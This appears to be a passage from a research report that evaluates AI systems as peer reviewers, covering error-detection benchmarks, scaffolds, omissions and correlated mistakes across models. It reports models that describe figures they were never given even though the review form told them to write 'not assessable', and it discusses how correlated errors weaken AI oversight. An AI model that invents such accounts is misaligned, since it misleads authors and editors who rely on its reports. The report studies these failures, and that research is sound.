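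- Story: the problem, the gap in earlier research and whether the evidence supports the main claim.
- Presentation: clarity and organisation.
- Evaluations: baselines, data and statistics, with a code interpreter.
- Correctness: equations, proofs and algorithms, also with a code interpreter.
- Significance: comparison with related work, with web search.

Next it drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and revised it. A different model looked for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identity, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

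Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors that GPT-5.4 had planted in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt to GPT-5 found 42.9% of them and the full system found 63.9%. The improvement was significant in all five categories, but it was not consistently larger where the system used a tool. The largest gain, from 35% to 67%, came in story errors, which the system checks without a tool. Detection of correctness errors, which uses the code interpreter, rose from 61% to 76%, about the same gain as for presentation errors, which are also checked without a tool. Going over the paper several times with narrow questions may have helped more than running code. Biswas and colleagues did not run the system without its tools, so their test cannot separate the two effects.

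Search seems to have done more to prevent invented references. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews through GPTZero, a commercial detection service. It labelled two as fake and was unsure about eight, but the researchers found that all ten existed. The only mistake among them was a wrong venue for one of the two labelled fake. The researchers did not check the other 1,346 by hand or measure how many references GPT-5 would have invented without search, but the low error rate contrasts sharply with complaints about fabricated citations in chatbot reviews. The check did not cover whether the references supported the points the reviewer made with them.

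The 5,834 responses to a survey of authors and conference reviewers were favourable overall. About 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated them 0.67 points higher than human reviews on a five-point scale for spotting technical errors, but also thought them somewhat more likely to contain technical errors. In written comments, the most frequent criticism was weak judgement of novelty and significance, although the significance stage was the one with access to the literature. That stage was told to disregard preprints, so it may have missed the newest competing work. Only 14% of the conference reviewers said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. People who answer an optional survey may not be typical, and the respondents knew which reviews came from the AI.

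### Checks before submission

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, the service that NeurIPS offers its authors, applies the same idea earlier, while authors can still correct their papers. Its first trial was at the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), where most papers depend on the correctness of their proofs. The conference's announcement, STOC's *Experimental Program*, describes an optional service built on Gemini and optimised for mathematical rigour. In *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, Woodruff, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who ran the trial with three Google researchers, invited authors to take part. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* lists simple errors, inconsistent variables and subtle gaps in logic among the faults that delay theoretical work.

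In January 2026, ICML offered a version of the tool tuned for machine learning. Jayaram and colleagues report that the programme handled about 4,500 papers in 13 days and returned comments within roughly half an hour. According to ICML, 94% of survey respondents found the feedback helpful and 85% said it had made their paper clearer. ICLR has since made the tool available to its authors too.

These surveys measure satisfaction among authors who chose to take part. They give no detection rate, and a report that an author found helpful could still have missed an error that invalidates the paper. The retest on real errors from the SPOT benchmark is stronger evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro found far more of the faulty equations and proofs inside Google's scaffold than from one prompt. But Google describes the scaffold as a pipeline focused on reasoning, so most of that improvement may come from extra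 rounds of reasoning and little from search or computer algebra.

Checking before submission also makes false alarms less harmful. An author who knows the proof can often dismiss a mistaken objection in a few minutes, while an editor who reads it in a referee report may not be able to tell it is mistaken and could hold it against the paper.

### Where errors still get through

Tools work well on a flaw when the reviewer can state a definite question and look up or compute the answer, such as whether a reference exists or whether a column of figures adds up. The scaffold still has to select the questions, and much of the remaining failure now comes from poor selection.

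In Skepthical's astrophysics reviews, the numerics module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the whole system caught. It missed the others because it had never selected those statements for checking, which was also the main cause of failure in the citation module. The mathematics module, the most elaborate tool in the system, contributed the least to detection. It identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors reported, and models that read the whole paper for general issues, without computer algebra, found most of the others. The mathematics module may still have helped to keep false alarms down.

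AI reviewers can also find an error and then leave it out of the final review. In the AAAI test, the significance stage found 53% of the planted errors in its own category, but only 45% appeared in the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer that keeps a log of evidence as it reads, and it sometimes noted an error in the log but omitted it from the review. A step that shortens a report or removes weak criticisms will sometimes remove a good criticism too.

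An invented example shows how these losses add up. Suppose a reviewer selects 60% of the faulty claims for checking, manages to retrieve the source for 90% of those, judges 90% of them correctly and keeps 90% of its findings in the report. It will report

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 44%

of the errors. A better model that judged every retrieved source correctly would raise the total only to 49%. Selecting 90% of the faulty claims, with everything else unchanged, would raise it to 66%. Some of that improvement is simply for sale, since Zubeldia and colleagues capped the number of citation checks to limit the cost. They could let Skepthical check every cited claim whose source it can download, and no advance in models would be necessary.

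These tools cannot address other flaws. A literature search can show that a cited paper used a different method, but not whether the difference matters. Running code can confirm that a mean is correct even when the authors measured the wrong thing.

### Whether stronger models make scaffolds unnecessary

The founders of the Alignment journal worry that better models will soon make custom reviewing software obsolete. Nguyen and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they ran the same scaffold, OpenAIReview, on six models of different strength. OpenAIReview splits a paper into passages and reviews them one at a time. With each passage, the model receives the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. A last step removes duplicate comments. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, OpenAIReview uses no literature search or code, so the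 test shows what structured reading adds.

The first three columns of figures come from their results on 24 papers in eight fields. The last column is the gain divided by the share of errors the single prompt missed.

| Model | Single prompt (%) | OpenAIReview (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as a share of missed errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8 | 71.6 | 11.8 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3 | 68.1 | 13.8 | 30 |
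| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0 | 55.8 | 24.8 | 36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4 | 52.6 | 21.2 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4 | 45.4 | 14.0 | 20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7 | 33.0 | 18.3 | 21 |

The strength of the model mattered more than the scaffold. GPT-5.5 with one prompt did better than any of the four cheaper models inside OpenAIReview. The scaffold recovered between 20% and 36% of the errors each model had missed, and the two frontier models were in the middle of that range, behind two of the cheaper models and ahead of the other two. The frontier models gained the fewest points, which seems to support the journal's founders, but a model that already finds 60% of the errors has fewer left to gain. On this evidence, a scaffold adds less to better models but still helps them.

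The kind of scaffold matters too. The other two systems in the test, coarse and the commercial Reviewer3, did worse than a plain prompt on most comparisons. On DeepSeek's model, coarse found 20.7% of the errors, while the plain prompt found 31.0%. Reviewer3, whose underlying model is not public, found 26.5%. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because both systems report only the five to ten most important problems. An editor might prefer such a report, so a low detection rate does not make these systems bad reviewers, but adding steps to a model can reduce the number of errors it reports.

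OpenAIReview gained most on errors that require a reader to connect different parts of a paper. With GPT-5.5, it raised detection from 67% to 85% for errors in experiments and from 67% to 83% for false claims, but only from 46% to 47% for small alterations to equations and numbers. Code and computer algebra can check for errors of this last kind, so a system that combined careful reading with such tools might do better than either alone. Another option is to run several models. The six models used in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, 11.7 points more than GPT-5.5 alone.

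The evidence for computing tools is weaker than the evidence for structured reading. Zubeldia and colleagues compared results with and without tools under otherwise equal conditions for only one model, Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt and no tools found 90.5% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, while Claude Code with tools and detailed instructions found 71.4%. A strong model may therefore need little help to notice a wrong equation, but tools could still help it avoid false alarms by letting it check a suspected error with code before reporting it.

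Retrieval is the part that better models seem least likely to replace. A larger model can draw on more papers from its training, and in machine learning this was already enough to match Skepthical. But training doesn't cover papers that appeared after it ended, and retrieval gives an editor a passage to inspect, which an answer drawn from training doesn't, even when it is correct. It is unclear whether frontier models of late 2026 will look up sources without a scaffold that forces them to. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 didn't open a single cited paper, even though it had access to the literature and detailed instructions.

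## Whether AI reviewers notice faulty reasoning and missing information

An AI reviewer with a search tool can check whether a cited study reports a figure such as 14.3%, but only if it runs the search. It seldom has such a specific question to look up when the flaw is faulty reasoning or missing information.

### Breaking one link in a paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tried to test reasoning separately from knowledge. They divide a paper's research logic into four levels: the method (the experimental set-up), the results it produced, the conclusions drawn from those results, and the findings, which present the conclusions as a contribution to knowledge. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions beneath it are sound and together support it, and conclusions depend on results in the same way. A result is sound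 only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. By this definition, one faulty step makes the whole paper unsound, which is a stricter standard than most referees would apply.

Judging the method takes knowledge of the field, but a careful reader can check the other links from the paper alone. If a model fails to check those links correctly, gaps in its knowledge of the literature would not explain the failure.

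Dycke and Gurevych used 133 accepted papers from AI and computational linguistics conferences. They had GPT-4o-mini extract each paper's research logic and then damage it, which gave 391 faulty versions. Some edits changed a finding by presenting a correlation as a cause, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a condition. Others added a result that the experiments never produced, or weakened a result that a conclusion relied on. One paper, for example, reported that its spoken-language model did better than text-only baselines and earlier speech models. The edited version kept the same experiments but said the model outperformed "all existing models", which includes models that nobody tested.

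An AI reviewer may write a different report after even a trivial change to the text. To measure this, Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 versions of the papers with harmless changes. They switched sentences between active and passive, changed American spelling to British, added small language errors, or moved tables and captions to the end.

Twelve AI reviewers then read the originals and the edited versions. Nine used one prompt and a single model, which was GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 or one of two DeepSeek models. The others were TreeReviewer, in which several model instances work together, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, two small models fine-tuned on peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych compared each review of an edited paper with the same system's review of the original on three measures. If the system noticed the broken logic, its review of the edited paper should have more comments about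 soundness, a smaller share of positive statements and a lower overall score.

To rank the systems, they calculated the following for each of the three measures and took the average:

z = |mean effect of harmful edits − mean effect of harmless edits| / standard deviation of the harmless effect.

Suppose a reviewer's score falls by 0.3 points on average after a harmful edit and by 0.1 after a harmless one, and the changes after harmless edits have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then z for the score is (0.3 − 0.1)/1 = 0.2. If z is 0.1 for each of the other two measures, the average of the three is 0.13.

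Reviewer2 scored highest of the twelve real systems, at 0.126, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.078. DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest, at 0.018. None of the twelve reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits on any of the three measures. Two of the 36 comparisons had p-values below 0.05 before correction for multiple testing, about as many as chance alone would produce. To check the method, Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer by adding a comment about the planted flaw to existing reviews and lowering the reviews' ratings. This simulated reviewer scored 1.702, and its reaction was significant on all three measures.

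### How much the experiment proves

Dycke and Gurevych conclude that AI reviewers "clearly lack this skill", but their evidence supports this only for the twelve systems they ran between May and July 2025. Several of those systems used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from July 2024.

They also found no clear link between a model's size and its performance. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.072, four times as much as the far larger DeepSeek-V3. This is probably weak evidence against the scaling argument. If none of the systems reacts measurably to the flaws, their ranking is probably mostly noise, which would hide any link with size.

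Dycke and Gurevych measured the average change in the reviews and did not count how often a review mentioned the planted flaw, because a good referee may leave out a minor fault when a paper has worse ones. But a reviewer can catch a fair number of flaws without changing the average much. For example, a reviewer's count of soundness comments might vary between versions with a standard deviation of 3. If the reviewer adds one comment about the flaw in 30% of the faulty papers, the mean rises by 0.3, so z is 0.1 for that measure. With 391 harmful and 540 harmless edits, a difference needs to be roughly 0.13 standard deviations to reach significance (treating the reviews as independent). This reviewer could therefore appear not to react to the flaws at all. A reviewer that always lists five weaknesses might do even worse on this measure, because a comment about the planted flaw could replace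 another comment about soundness.

This may help explain a disagreement with earlier work, in which GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of errors. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the earlier work's errors, many of which a model could recognise from memory, such as a mistake in a well-known formula. That is plausible, but the two kinds of test also measure different things.

The comparison with the ideal reviewer also exaggerates the gap. The simulated reviewer paraphrased one existing review, so about 96% of its points stayed the same after a harmless edit. The overlap was 27% to 57% for the real systems that Dycke and Gurevych checked. The simulated reviewer's consistency gives it a smaller standard deviation and therefore a larger z, so a real system that mentioned every flaw would probably still score well below 1.702. The low overlap is troubling in itself, because changing a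 paper's spelling or layout can replace about half of the points in its review.

The quality of the edits matters less. Three researchers in the field examined a sample and judged that 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness. If the other 10% did no harm, they would shrink a real effect by about a tenth, too little to produce a null result. However, the three researchers often disagreed about which edits were harmful, especially when the change was slight, such as adding the word "significant". Human referees might let many of these slight changes pass too, but the experiment did not include human referees for comparison.

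Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who used these systems to help select papers. The systems' scores did not fall measurably when a paper's claims no longer followed from its evidence, and an editor needs the score to fall whether or not the review mentions the flaw.

Dycke and Gurevych have published their edited papers, so anyone can repeat the experiment with a late-2026 model. It would take 1,064 reviews, one for each original and each edited version, and cost about $320 at the 30 cents per paper that Litvak paid for GPT-5.5. Also recording whether each review mentions the planted flaw would make the run more informative.

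### A benchmark with higher detection rates

In October 2026, Teo and colleagues published a benchmark of 1,164 contradictions planted in research papers. Their own reviewing system caught 28% of them with a single review of each paper and 41% with four reviews combined. Four reviews caught 73% of the contradictions in papers' main claims, but most of the benchmark's contradictions are in less central passages.

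The system runs on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and reads a paper three times, first writing an outline, then taking detailed critical notes, and finally writing the review. Teo and colleagues compared it with three earlier systems that use OpenAI's GPT models.

| System | Model | Main claims caught (%) | All contradictions caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' system, four reviews | Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 41.0 |
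| The same, one review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8 | 28.3 |
| The same, three readings merged into one prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 24.8 |
| LLM-Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4 | 16.4 |
| LLM-Review | GPT | 14.6 | 6.4 |
| AI Reviewer | GPT | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| AgentReview | GPT | 14.8 | 6.0 |

Replacing GPT with Claude in LLM-Review raised its overall detection rate from 6% to 16%. Teo and colleagues also stopped cutting the papers short, which accounts for some of the gain. The original LLM-Review read only about 6,500 tokens of a paper, so it must often have missed the altered passage. Teo and colleagues' own system did better with the same model, but its three separate readings contributed little, since a single merged prompt reached almost 25%. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the instructions, which tell the model to check whether the paper has supported its claims.

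The planted contradictions are often blunter than the edits in Dycke and Gurevych's experiment. One paper claims that CLIP, a model that links images and text, can use its own image encoder to defend itself against attacks. The altered version claims to show that the encoder is not enough for a defence, while the rest of the paper still describes one that works. A reader is much more likely to notice this than a claim to have beaten "all existing models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out within about a month of each other, so a newer generation of models can't explain the different results of the two experiments.

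Some of the other planted errors may be impossible to catch. In a less central passage of the CLIP paper, the edit changed several experimental settings, including the size of the permitted counterattack from 4/255 to 8/255. The new values contradict nothing in the paper unless it gives the old ones elsewhere. Such errors may partly explain the low detection rates in passages far from the main claims.

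The benchmark is easier than real reviewing in other respects. People who read 50 of the contradictions judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, which could alert a reviewer. Teo and colleagues also tried their system on 211 withdrawn preprints whose authors had explained what was wrong. Its reviews raised the stated problem in 16% of cases and a similar one in 26%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some explanations were as vague as "a flaw in Lemma 9". Most of these papers came from mathematics and physics, but the system's prompts were written for machine learning.

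### Unseen figures and unchecked figures

Alharbi's audit of August 2026 is less encouraging. Two open models caught only 12% of planted errors with an ordinary prompt. But Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a statement that a method "significantly outperforms" another with *p* = 0.08. A reviewer can spot that error within one sentence. Neither model caught any reversed trends, where the text said that accuracy got worse with depth but the tables still showed it getting better.

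The models also differed from each other. When a number in the abstract disagreed with the results, Pixtral-Large noticed in 36% of cases from the text alone, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B noticed in 1%. (Pixtral-Large had proposed the planted errors itself and also judged whether the reviews had caught them, which may have given it an advantage.)

Each model reviewed every paper both as text only and with its figures. The review form asked for a comment on the figures and told the model to write "not assessable" if it had no figures. Half of the text-only reviews described the figures anyway. A paper's text usually discusses its figures, so the models could draw on it to invent a description. An author who received such a review could not easily tell that the reviewer had never seen the figures.

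Supplying the figures did not help. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%, and both models gave higher scores. Both models were old by August 2026, and newer ones might make better use of images.

*When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of the 31 papers used, human referees had found a real conflict between a figure or table and the text. In one paper, the third of three set-ups takes text as its input according to the caption, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. The models received the full PDF and a neutral request for a review.

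Of the 1,445 reviews, 61% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the conflict. The true rate may be lower, because when two of the researchers reread 19 of the reviews that the grading models had accepted, they both agreed with the graders on only 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted reviews. The graders accepted 15% of its reviews and less than 1% of those by the other five models. The models also did not seem to single out the flawed figures, since they mentioned a flawed figure only slightly more often than the nearest sound one (58% against 54%, a difference that could be due to chance).

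In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time. With the neutral prompt, the models identified the conflict in 4.3% of reviews. When the prompt named the figure, without saying anything was wrong with it, the rate rose to 20.4%. A general instruction to look for inconsistencies made no clear difference, and neither did drawing a border around the figure in the earlier run. When the models chose which figures to check based on how central each was to the paper, the rate was 4.8%. Their top three choices included the flawed figure in only a third of the runs.

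This resembles the way models can recognise a flaw when asked about it but fail to raise it unprompted. That explains only part of the failure, because even when the models had information about where to look, they missed about four in five conflicts.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model accounts for much of the variation, as it did when Zubeldia and colleagues compared frontier models. Claude models did far better than the others in both Teo's and Zhang's tests. A study without Claude would have reported that AI reviewers catch almost no conflicts between figures and text.

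Instructions also matter, though less consistently. Adding a sentence on verification almost doubled the detection rate in Alharbi's test, while a general instruction had no clear effect in Zhang and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Alharbi told the models what to compare, for instance the numbers in the abstract with those in the tables. A reviewer told only to "check for inconsistencies" in a 17-page paper has to choose among hundreds of possible comparisons. In addition, many of the errors in Alharbi's test were contradictions within the text, which are easier for models to detect than conflicts between the text and an image.

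The type of error may matter most. An error within one sentence is easy to spot, and so is a main claim that the rest of the paper repeatedly contradicts. Reviewers have more trouble when the conflict is only between two distant passages, or between a passage and a figure. In the edits that widened a claim beyond what the experiments support, no two statements need conflict, so the reviewer has to work out how broad a claim the experiments would support.

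On this evidence, language models' trouble noticing faulty reasoning doesn't look permanent. A system from 2025 could catch most contradictions of a paper's main claim. But the newer models in Zhang and colleagues' test still missed nearly all the conflicts between figures and text, so the progress in mathematics and coding has not yet carried over to every kind of checking.

### Why omissions are harder than contradictions

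One of Dycke and Gurevych's edits removed a condition from a finding. Such an edit might change "the method works on short texts" to "the method works", which is false because the condition is missing. A reviewer may be able to recover the condition from the experiments. Other omissions, such as the seven that every system missed in Litvak's test, may be harder or impossible to identify from the rest of the paper.

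*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest form of noticing missing text. A model received a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. For example, the copy of a sequence that runs 117, 121, 125, 129 might lack 121. The task needs no expertise, and the two documents together averaged about 5,000 tokens, much less than a typical research paper.

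The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, reached an average F1 of 71%. GPT-4.1 reached 49% and GPT-4o 42%. No model exceeded 40% on the code changes. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are an outdated measure of what frontier models can do.

Fu and colleagues also inserted unrelated lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored close to 99.5%, but one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 30% at identifying deleted lines.

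Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate different parts of a text. As a model processes each token, it compares a query with a key for every token it can draw on, and takes most of its information from those whose keys match. An inserted line has keys that stand out from those of the poem, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy for the model to match. When Fu and colleagues put a marker in place of each deleted line, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

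The result fits their hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The marker also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would help almost any reader. The deleted line is still in the complete document, so a model could find it by looking for each line of that document in the copy. The reasoning models may have done something like this, since they often produced several times as much text as the document contained. But reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% for the two models that Fu and colleagues tested both with and without it.

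Even if attention handles gaps badly, a model that can run code could solve the whole task with an ordinary file-comparison program, because the task supplies a complete version. A referee has no complete version of the paper to compare it with. To notice that the authors never say how they chose their participants, the referee has to know that papers of this kind normally explain this. Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for refereeing because a paper may leave out only one important fact.

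### What checklists and records could change

A list of specific questions might give a reviewer a place to start looking for omissions, which the question "is anything missing?" does not. The best evidence comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes in which simpler remedies had failed. Each test compared a flawed note with a correct version of the same note. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

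The researchers then changed the task by having a model list the facts established in the consultation and check whether the note contained each one. The simplest version, which did everything in a single call, flagged 37% of the notes with an omission and 6% of the complete ones. A more elaborate version with separate steps flagged 25% and 3%. About a third of the improvement came from having a list, and the rest from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Both versions still missed most of the omissions, and they failed when the note mentioned the missing fact under another heading.

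The model could draw up that list because it had a transcript of the consultation. For a research paper, a reporting checklist could partly replace the transcript. Under CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, authors should report how many participants were lost or excluded after randomisation, and why. Suppose again that the authors dropped twelve patients without mentioning it. If 200 patients entered the trial according to the paper but its main table covers 188, the checklist gives the reviewer a reason to compare the two numbers. If the paper gives 188 throughout, the reviewer can at least report that it doesn't mention exclusions, and the editor can ask the authors, who will probably answer honestly if they merely forgot.

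A checklist can produce false complaints, though. If it has 30 items and the reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly marking each one as missing, 79% of complete papers will receive at least one false complaint (1 − 0.95³⁰, if the mistakes are independent). A general checklist also can't include a question that matters only for one unusual experiment. A model could write extra questions for each paper, but thinking of the right ones is the original difficulty.

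Records from outside the paper could help when authors conceal something. If a paper reports 188 patients, that number wouldn't match a preregistration that planned for 200 or a deposited dataset with 200 rows. The omission would then show up as a contradiction between two documents, which is easier to detect. Luo and colleagues' auditor did much better once it had the code and logs, which suggests that such records can help substantially.

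The reviewer would still have to compare these records with the paper. Zhang and colleagues' models had both the figure and the text but rarely compared them unprompted, so a journal would do better to build the comparison into the scaffold than just to attach the preregistration. It would also need someone to judge the discrepancies, since researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as slow recruitment. The comparison also depends on complete records. If researchers deposit data for only the 188 patients they analysed and never registered a target sample size, the dataset will match the paper and the comparison won't reveal that patients are missing.

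## Whether AI reviewers miss the same errors and can be gamed

An editor worried that an AI reviewer will miss an omission or misread a figure can run a second one, but this helps only if the second reviewer catches errors the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of a paper's errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors, so together they find 84%. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still find only 60%.

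Most pairs fall somewhere between. If the reviewers miss shares *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√[*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)].

With *q*₁ = *q*₂ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.4, both miss 25.6% of the errors, so the pair finds about 74%.

AI reviewers that judge papers alike are also easier to game. If a certain way of writing earns higher scores from every model, an author who learns it by testing papers on one model can expect higher scores from the others.

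### How far pooling falls short

In Litvak's test, the nine runs of general models missed between 29 and 64 of the 100 planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, the share that all nine missed would be

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 = 0.0005,

and the pool would have caught over 99.9 of the 100. It caught 91. The same calculation gives a shortfall in two other tests.

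| Pool | One review, best model (%) | Pool if misses were independent (%) | Actual pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak: nine runs of seven models | 71 | 99.9 | 91 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: six models in OpenAIReview | 71.6 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Teo and colleagues: four reviews by one model | 28.3 | 73.6 | 41.0 |

The shortfall is largest where a single model reviewed each paper four times, which suggests that a model mostly repeats its own misses.

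But part of the gap arises because some errors are hard for every system. Suppose that all the general models were unable to detect the same nine of Litvak's errors, and that they missed the other 91 independently. The pool would still be expected to catch 91, to within a hundredth of an error. The real pattern is less simple, since the two commercial tools caught two of the nine, but the total of 91 does not show that the models tend to miss the same errors beyond those few.

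Why AI reviewers all miss an error matters to an editor who is deciding whether to add a human referee, but not to one who will use only AI reviewers. A human would probably also miss an error that is hard for everyone, but might catch one that models miss because they learned from similar data. At least one of the seven errors that every system missed may be of the second kind, since Litvak thinks a careful referee would have asked about it.

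### Whether stronger models make more similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) claims that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is the most direct argument that scaling could worsen a flaw.

Raw agreement can't test this, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will be both right or both wrong on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Goel and colleagues therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

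κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Older versions of this measure counted two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues count them as disagreement and use the probability each model gives to every option, not only its top choice. For example, if only top choices count, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.28.

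They applied the measure to 130 open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that copies and closely related models would not inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

If the same holds for reviewing, a second AI reviewer will add less with each generation of models, but the pair won't necessarily get worse. Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of errors, with a correlation of 0.1 between their misses. Together they find 82%. If two newer reviewers each find 75%, with a correlation of 0.5, together they find 84%. The second reviewer now adds 9 percentage points instead of 22, but the pair misses slightly fewer errors.

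The results of a separate study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), agree with those of Goel and colleagues. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer.

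*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) casts doubt on how to interpret both results, because both studies calculate chance agreement as if all questions were equally hard. (Nikhil Garg also co-wrote Kim's paper.) If two unrelated models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more than that calculation predicts. Jo and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then looked for agreement that these did not explain. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

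This does not settle the matter, because difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the method attributes the shared errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of near-identical simple prediction programs, which appeared unrelated until the researchers added programs of other kinds to the analysis. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right for language models. Goel and colleagues had dismissed difficulty as a major cause because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

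Studies of 2026 models mostly find the same association. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of frontier judges from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, while the correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause, but mistakes in the answer key could be part of it. If 2% of the key is wrong, those questions could make up 40% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 95%, but at most 7% of the errors of one that scores 70%. Good models that answered those questions correctly would all be marked wrong on them, which would make their errors look more correlated than they are.

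In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of common sense on 12 models, the failures of weaker open models overlapped most and those of Claude Opus 4.7 were the least like any other model's. This looks like a counterexample, but the test measured raw overlap, which is bound to be higher for models that fail often. Two models that fail independently would share two thirds of their combined failures if each failed 80% of the questions, but only a ninth if each failed 20%.

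*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that, at a given level of capability, models failed together less often when their text suggested that they generated it in different ways.

Goel's claim is plausible but unproven for reviewing, because all these tests used questions with set answers and none asked models to find faults in a paper. Anyone could run a small direct test on Litvak's published outputs by checking whether the models he ran in June overlapped more in the errors they missed than the models he ran in March.

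### How alike AI reviews are

In the ICML position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that conferences should not use current AI systems to write reviews. They measured similarity in actual reviews, using the 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram had checked, including the 15,899 it classed as fully AI-generated.

Baumann and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each review into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its content and style. They measured the similarity of two reviews by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is near 1 when the reviews discuss similar things in similar language. Within-paper similarity is the average over all pairs of reviews of the same paper, and across-paper similarity compares reviews of different papers. High across-paper similarity suggests generic reviewing,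 because different papers should prompt different comments.

The researchers compared real ICLR reviews across papers. Fully AI-generated reviews had a mean similarity of 0.486, against 0.467 for all the others, a difference of 4%. That is 0.29 standard deviations, so a random pair of AI reviews would be more alike than a random pair of the others about 58% of the time (assuming bell-shaped distributions). AI reviews were also longer, and among reviews of similar length the difference halved to 0.14 standard deviations. It grew to 0.35 when the researchers kept only the weaknesses and questions, so stock phrases in the summaries do not explain it. The comparison group included reviews people wrote with AI help, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it is.

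The differences were much larger in a simulation, for which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 of the papers using one fixed prompt.

| Comparison | Human reviews | AI reviews | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 | 8.7 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 | 27 |
| Different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 | 37.4 |
| Different papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.470 | 0.553 | 17.6 |

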